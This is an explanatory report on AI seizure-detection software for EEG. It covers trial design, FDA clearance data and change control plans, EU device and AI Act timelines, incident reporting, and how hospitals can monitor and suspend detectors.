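At hospitals without round-the-clock EEG reading, a trial could settle the question by comparing three groups: usual care, rapid EEG with a detector, and rapid EEG with a remote expert but no detector. Comparing the detector group with usual care would show whether imperfect detection is better than delayed or absent reading, while comparing the two rapid EEG groups would show whether the software adds any benefit beyond the EEG itself. The outcomes should include time to correct treatment, drugs given to patients without seizures, breathing complications and later disability.

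Such a trial would need about 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unnecessary treatment from 5% to 10% of patients, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* describes a stroke trial of this type, in which four centres were randomly assigned different times to start using software that detects blocked arteries. Among 243 treated patients, the time to starting clot removal fell by 11 minutes, but the trial did not establish that patients recovered better. A separate study found that accurate software for brain haemorrhage did not shorten radiologists' turnaround time.

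### Why the US regulates seizure software as a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion applies only if the software meets all four of these conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
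2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Seizure detectors don't meet the first condition. FDA's example is the electrocardiogram, in which electrodes pick up an electrical signal and software processes it into a waveform. EEG works the same way. A detector therefore remains subject to the device rules even if a neurologist checks every mark and the software displays an explanation for each one.

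Most seizure detectors reach the US market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that patients do better with it. Innolitics' *OMB · Automatic Event Detection Software For Full-Montage Electroencephalograph* counts 41 cleared devices in this category.

The cleared use also determines what a hospital can reasonably expect from a detector. Persyst 15's main detector is for adults, and its newborn detector is for babies born at or near term and less than two weeks old. Neither covers a ten-year-old, and Persyst warns that it has not tested seizure detection in patients under 18, so a hospital that uses the detector on a child is relying on its own evidence. The clearance also states that using fewer electrodes will lower sensitivity.

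### What the clearance files disclose

Companies' summaries describe test patients much better than they describe test hospitals. The summary of Ceribell's detector for ages one and over (FDA, 2025) covers 1,701 patients from acute care hospitals and gives separate results for three age groups. At the 10% burden level, the software raised 0.27 false positives an hour in children aged 1 to 11 and 0.13 in adults, or about 6.5 and 3.2 a day. Ceribell also analysed the results by site and called the variation "acceptable", but the summary doesn't name the hospitals or give their results, so a buyer can't tell whether any of them resembled its own.

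The summary for the infant version, also on FDA's website, shows why separate results matter. Ceribell required the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be at least 70% and the upper end for false positives to be no more than 0.446 an hour. Age is counted in weeks from the start of the mother's last period.

| Age | Sensitivity at 10% burden (interval) | False positives per hour (interval) | Sensitivity at 90% burden (interval) |
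|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 weeks | 88% (74–98%) | 0.357 (0.281–0.458) | 75% (60–100%) |
| 37–44 weeks | 91% (84–95%) | 0.153 (0.127–0.183) | 100% (75–100%) |
| Over 44 weeks | 98% (91–100%) | 0.219 (0.181–0.264) | 92% (63–100%) |
| All | 91% (86–95%) | 0.204 (0.180–0.230) | 91% (75–100%) |

The software passed because Ceribell applied the limits to all 713 infants together. On the preterm group alone, it would have failed on false positives at the 10% level and on sensitivity at the 90% level. That group had only eight episodes at the 90% level, too few to show much about the software's sensitivity in preterm infants. A unit that cares mainly for preterm babies should expect nearly nine false positives a day per baby, compared with fewer than four at a unit for babies born at term.

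Other files give less detail. Innolitics' *Retrospective inpatient EEG databases (ICU and EMU)* lists only 60 adults at two sites for an earlier Ceribell detector, and Innolitics' *REMI-AI Rapid Detection Module (REMI-AI RDM)* lists 44 patient records for a detector from Epitel. For Persyst 15, the public file contains the clearance letter and the permitted uses but no test results. According to 510k Database's *K252160 Persyst 15 EEG Review and Analysis Software*, the company filed a "statement" instead of a summary. Under US rules, a statement commits the company to provide its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing, so a hospital should request this information before buying.

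Publishing results by hospital is possible. In June 2026, the FDA cleared Ceribell software that removes artefacts from EEG, and the summary gives results for each of the three named test hospitals (FDA, 2026). The software's average advantage over Persyst's in signal-to-noise ratio was 1.12 decibels overall, but it was 2.01 at Temple, 1.25 at Stanford and only 0.05 at Massachusetts General. Buyers can therefore see the differences between hospitals, although these may be due to chance, with only 12 to 14 recordings per hospital.

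### Updates without a new clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan along with the original product, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. Selling a version that has changed significantly outside the plan is illegal.

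Ceribell has such a plan for both its detectors. The plan lets the company add training data and optimise the algorithm. Each new version must meet the existing limits on an independent set of recordings, and the company must update the manual and notify customers. Persyst 15 has no such plan, according to the 510k Database.

The arrangement lets a company correct a weakness quickly, but meeting the limits doesn't ensure that a new version is better at every hospital. Ceribell's detector for ages one and over had an overall sensitivity of 94% at the 10% burden level, with a lower bound of 90%. A later version with a lower bound of 71% would still meet the limit. The public summary includes no requirement that an update match the version it replaces, though the full plan may contain one. Hospitals therefore need to compare the two versions themselves. The plan covers Ceribell's changes, so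 it doesn't permit hospitals to retrain the software.

### The EU rules and the 2028 date

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to provide information for diagnosis or treatment. Such software is at least class IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient. An independent organisation (a notified body) must therefore assess a seizure detector before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer must then monitor the detector's performance and report serious incidents.

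The AI Act treats AI in devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk, which adds a second set of duties. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, wanted a single set of requirements under the device rules but did not get it.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law. Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices have the later date, moved from 2 August 2027. In the Act, "stand-alone" refers to a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not to software sold without hardware, as many seizure detectors are. A detector that is high-risk because it is a medical device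 has until August 2028 even if it is only software.

Chen (2026), in *Medical Device AI Now Has Until August 2028*, notes that human oversight is among the duties due then. Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

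This goes further than a label telling staff to consult an expert, because the hospital has to provide someone competent. But the Act does not require a neurologist on every night shift or set a time limit for checking an alert. A hospital could appoint a trained overseer who works office hours and have nobody to read the EEG overnight.

### What recalls and incident reports can show

As of 30 May 2026, FDA's TPLC page for the whole category of seizure and spike detection software listed 33 problem reports from 2022 to 2025, 21 of them from 2024. The most common problem was a crack, with nine reports, followed by unintended movement with six and breakage with five. These are physical faults, so many of the reports must concern hardware sold under the same product code.

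Only three entries list a software or program problem, and none of the problem codes describes a missed seizure or a false detection. The patient had no symptoms in 27 reports. One report lists a cardiac arrest, but the summary counts don't show whether the device contributed to it. The page also lists one recall, posted in February 2022, for a product from Natus Neurology. The recall was class II, the middle of FDA's three levels of seriousness, and no reason is given.

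These records can reveal a fault that somebody noticed and reported, but they can't provide an error rate, because they don't include the number of patients monitored and plainly omit most errors. At the rate Alsherbini and colleagues found, one hospital making 1,000 recordings a year would get about 60 false alerts for status epilepticus annually, far more than the 33 reports of every kind filed for the whole category in four years. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting a malfunction that injured nobody is voluntary. Staff may also regard a false alert as normal for a detector, and they can't report a missed seizure that nobody found.

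### Monitoring after release

Hospitals therefore need their own records. For stroke software, *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends tracking false alerts, missed cases, treatment times, results for different patient groups and any drift after equipment changes. The same list would suit a seizure detector, with some additions:

- **False alarms** per monitored patient per day, because the total rises with the number of patients.
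- **Missed seizures** in a random sample of unmarked EEG that experts read every month.
- **Treatment** after each alert, including who read the EEG and whether they did so before the first dose.
- **Software version, threshold and electrode set** for every recording, so that staff can connect a change in results with a change in the system.

Hospital networks should report these figures for each hospital and patient group. If a detector finds 80% of seizures at each of nine hospitals and 40% at a tenth, and all ten have the same number of seizures, the network average is 76%, which probably wouldn't raise concern. The manufacturer is in the best position to compare hospitals, but it learns about missed seizures only if the hospitals send it their experts' findings.

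A hospital should decide in advance which results will make it suspend the detector. Suppose experts normally find an average of one missed seizure in each month's sample. Four or more would occur by chance in about 2% of months, so the hospital could suspend the detector at four. If the true number of misses tripled, this rule would have only a 35% chance of catching the change in the first month and 73% within three months. Reviewing a larger sample each month would catch the change sooner. The hospital should also suspend the detector immediately after certain events, such as a connection fault that leaves patients unscored, an update that nobody tested locally, or serious harm after a wrong alert.

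The rule also has to name someone on every shift with the authority to turn the alerts off. A hospital with its own EEG readers can then go back to scheduled reading. A hospital that bought the detector because it had no readers needs another plan, such as a contract for remote reading or an agreement to transfer patients. Without that plan, staff will be under pressure to keep a faulty detector running because they would otherwise have no monitoring.
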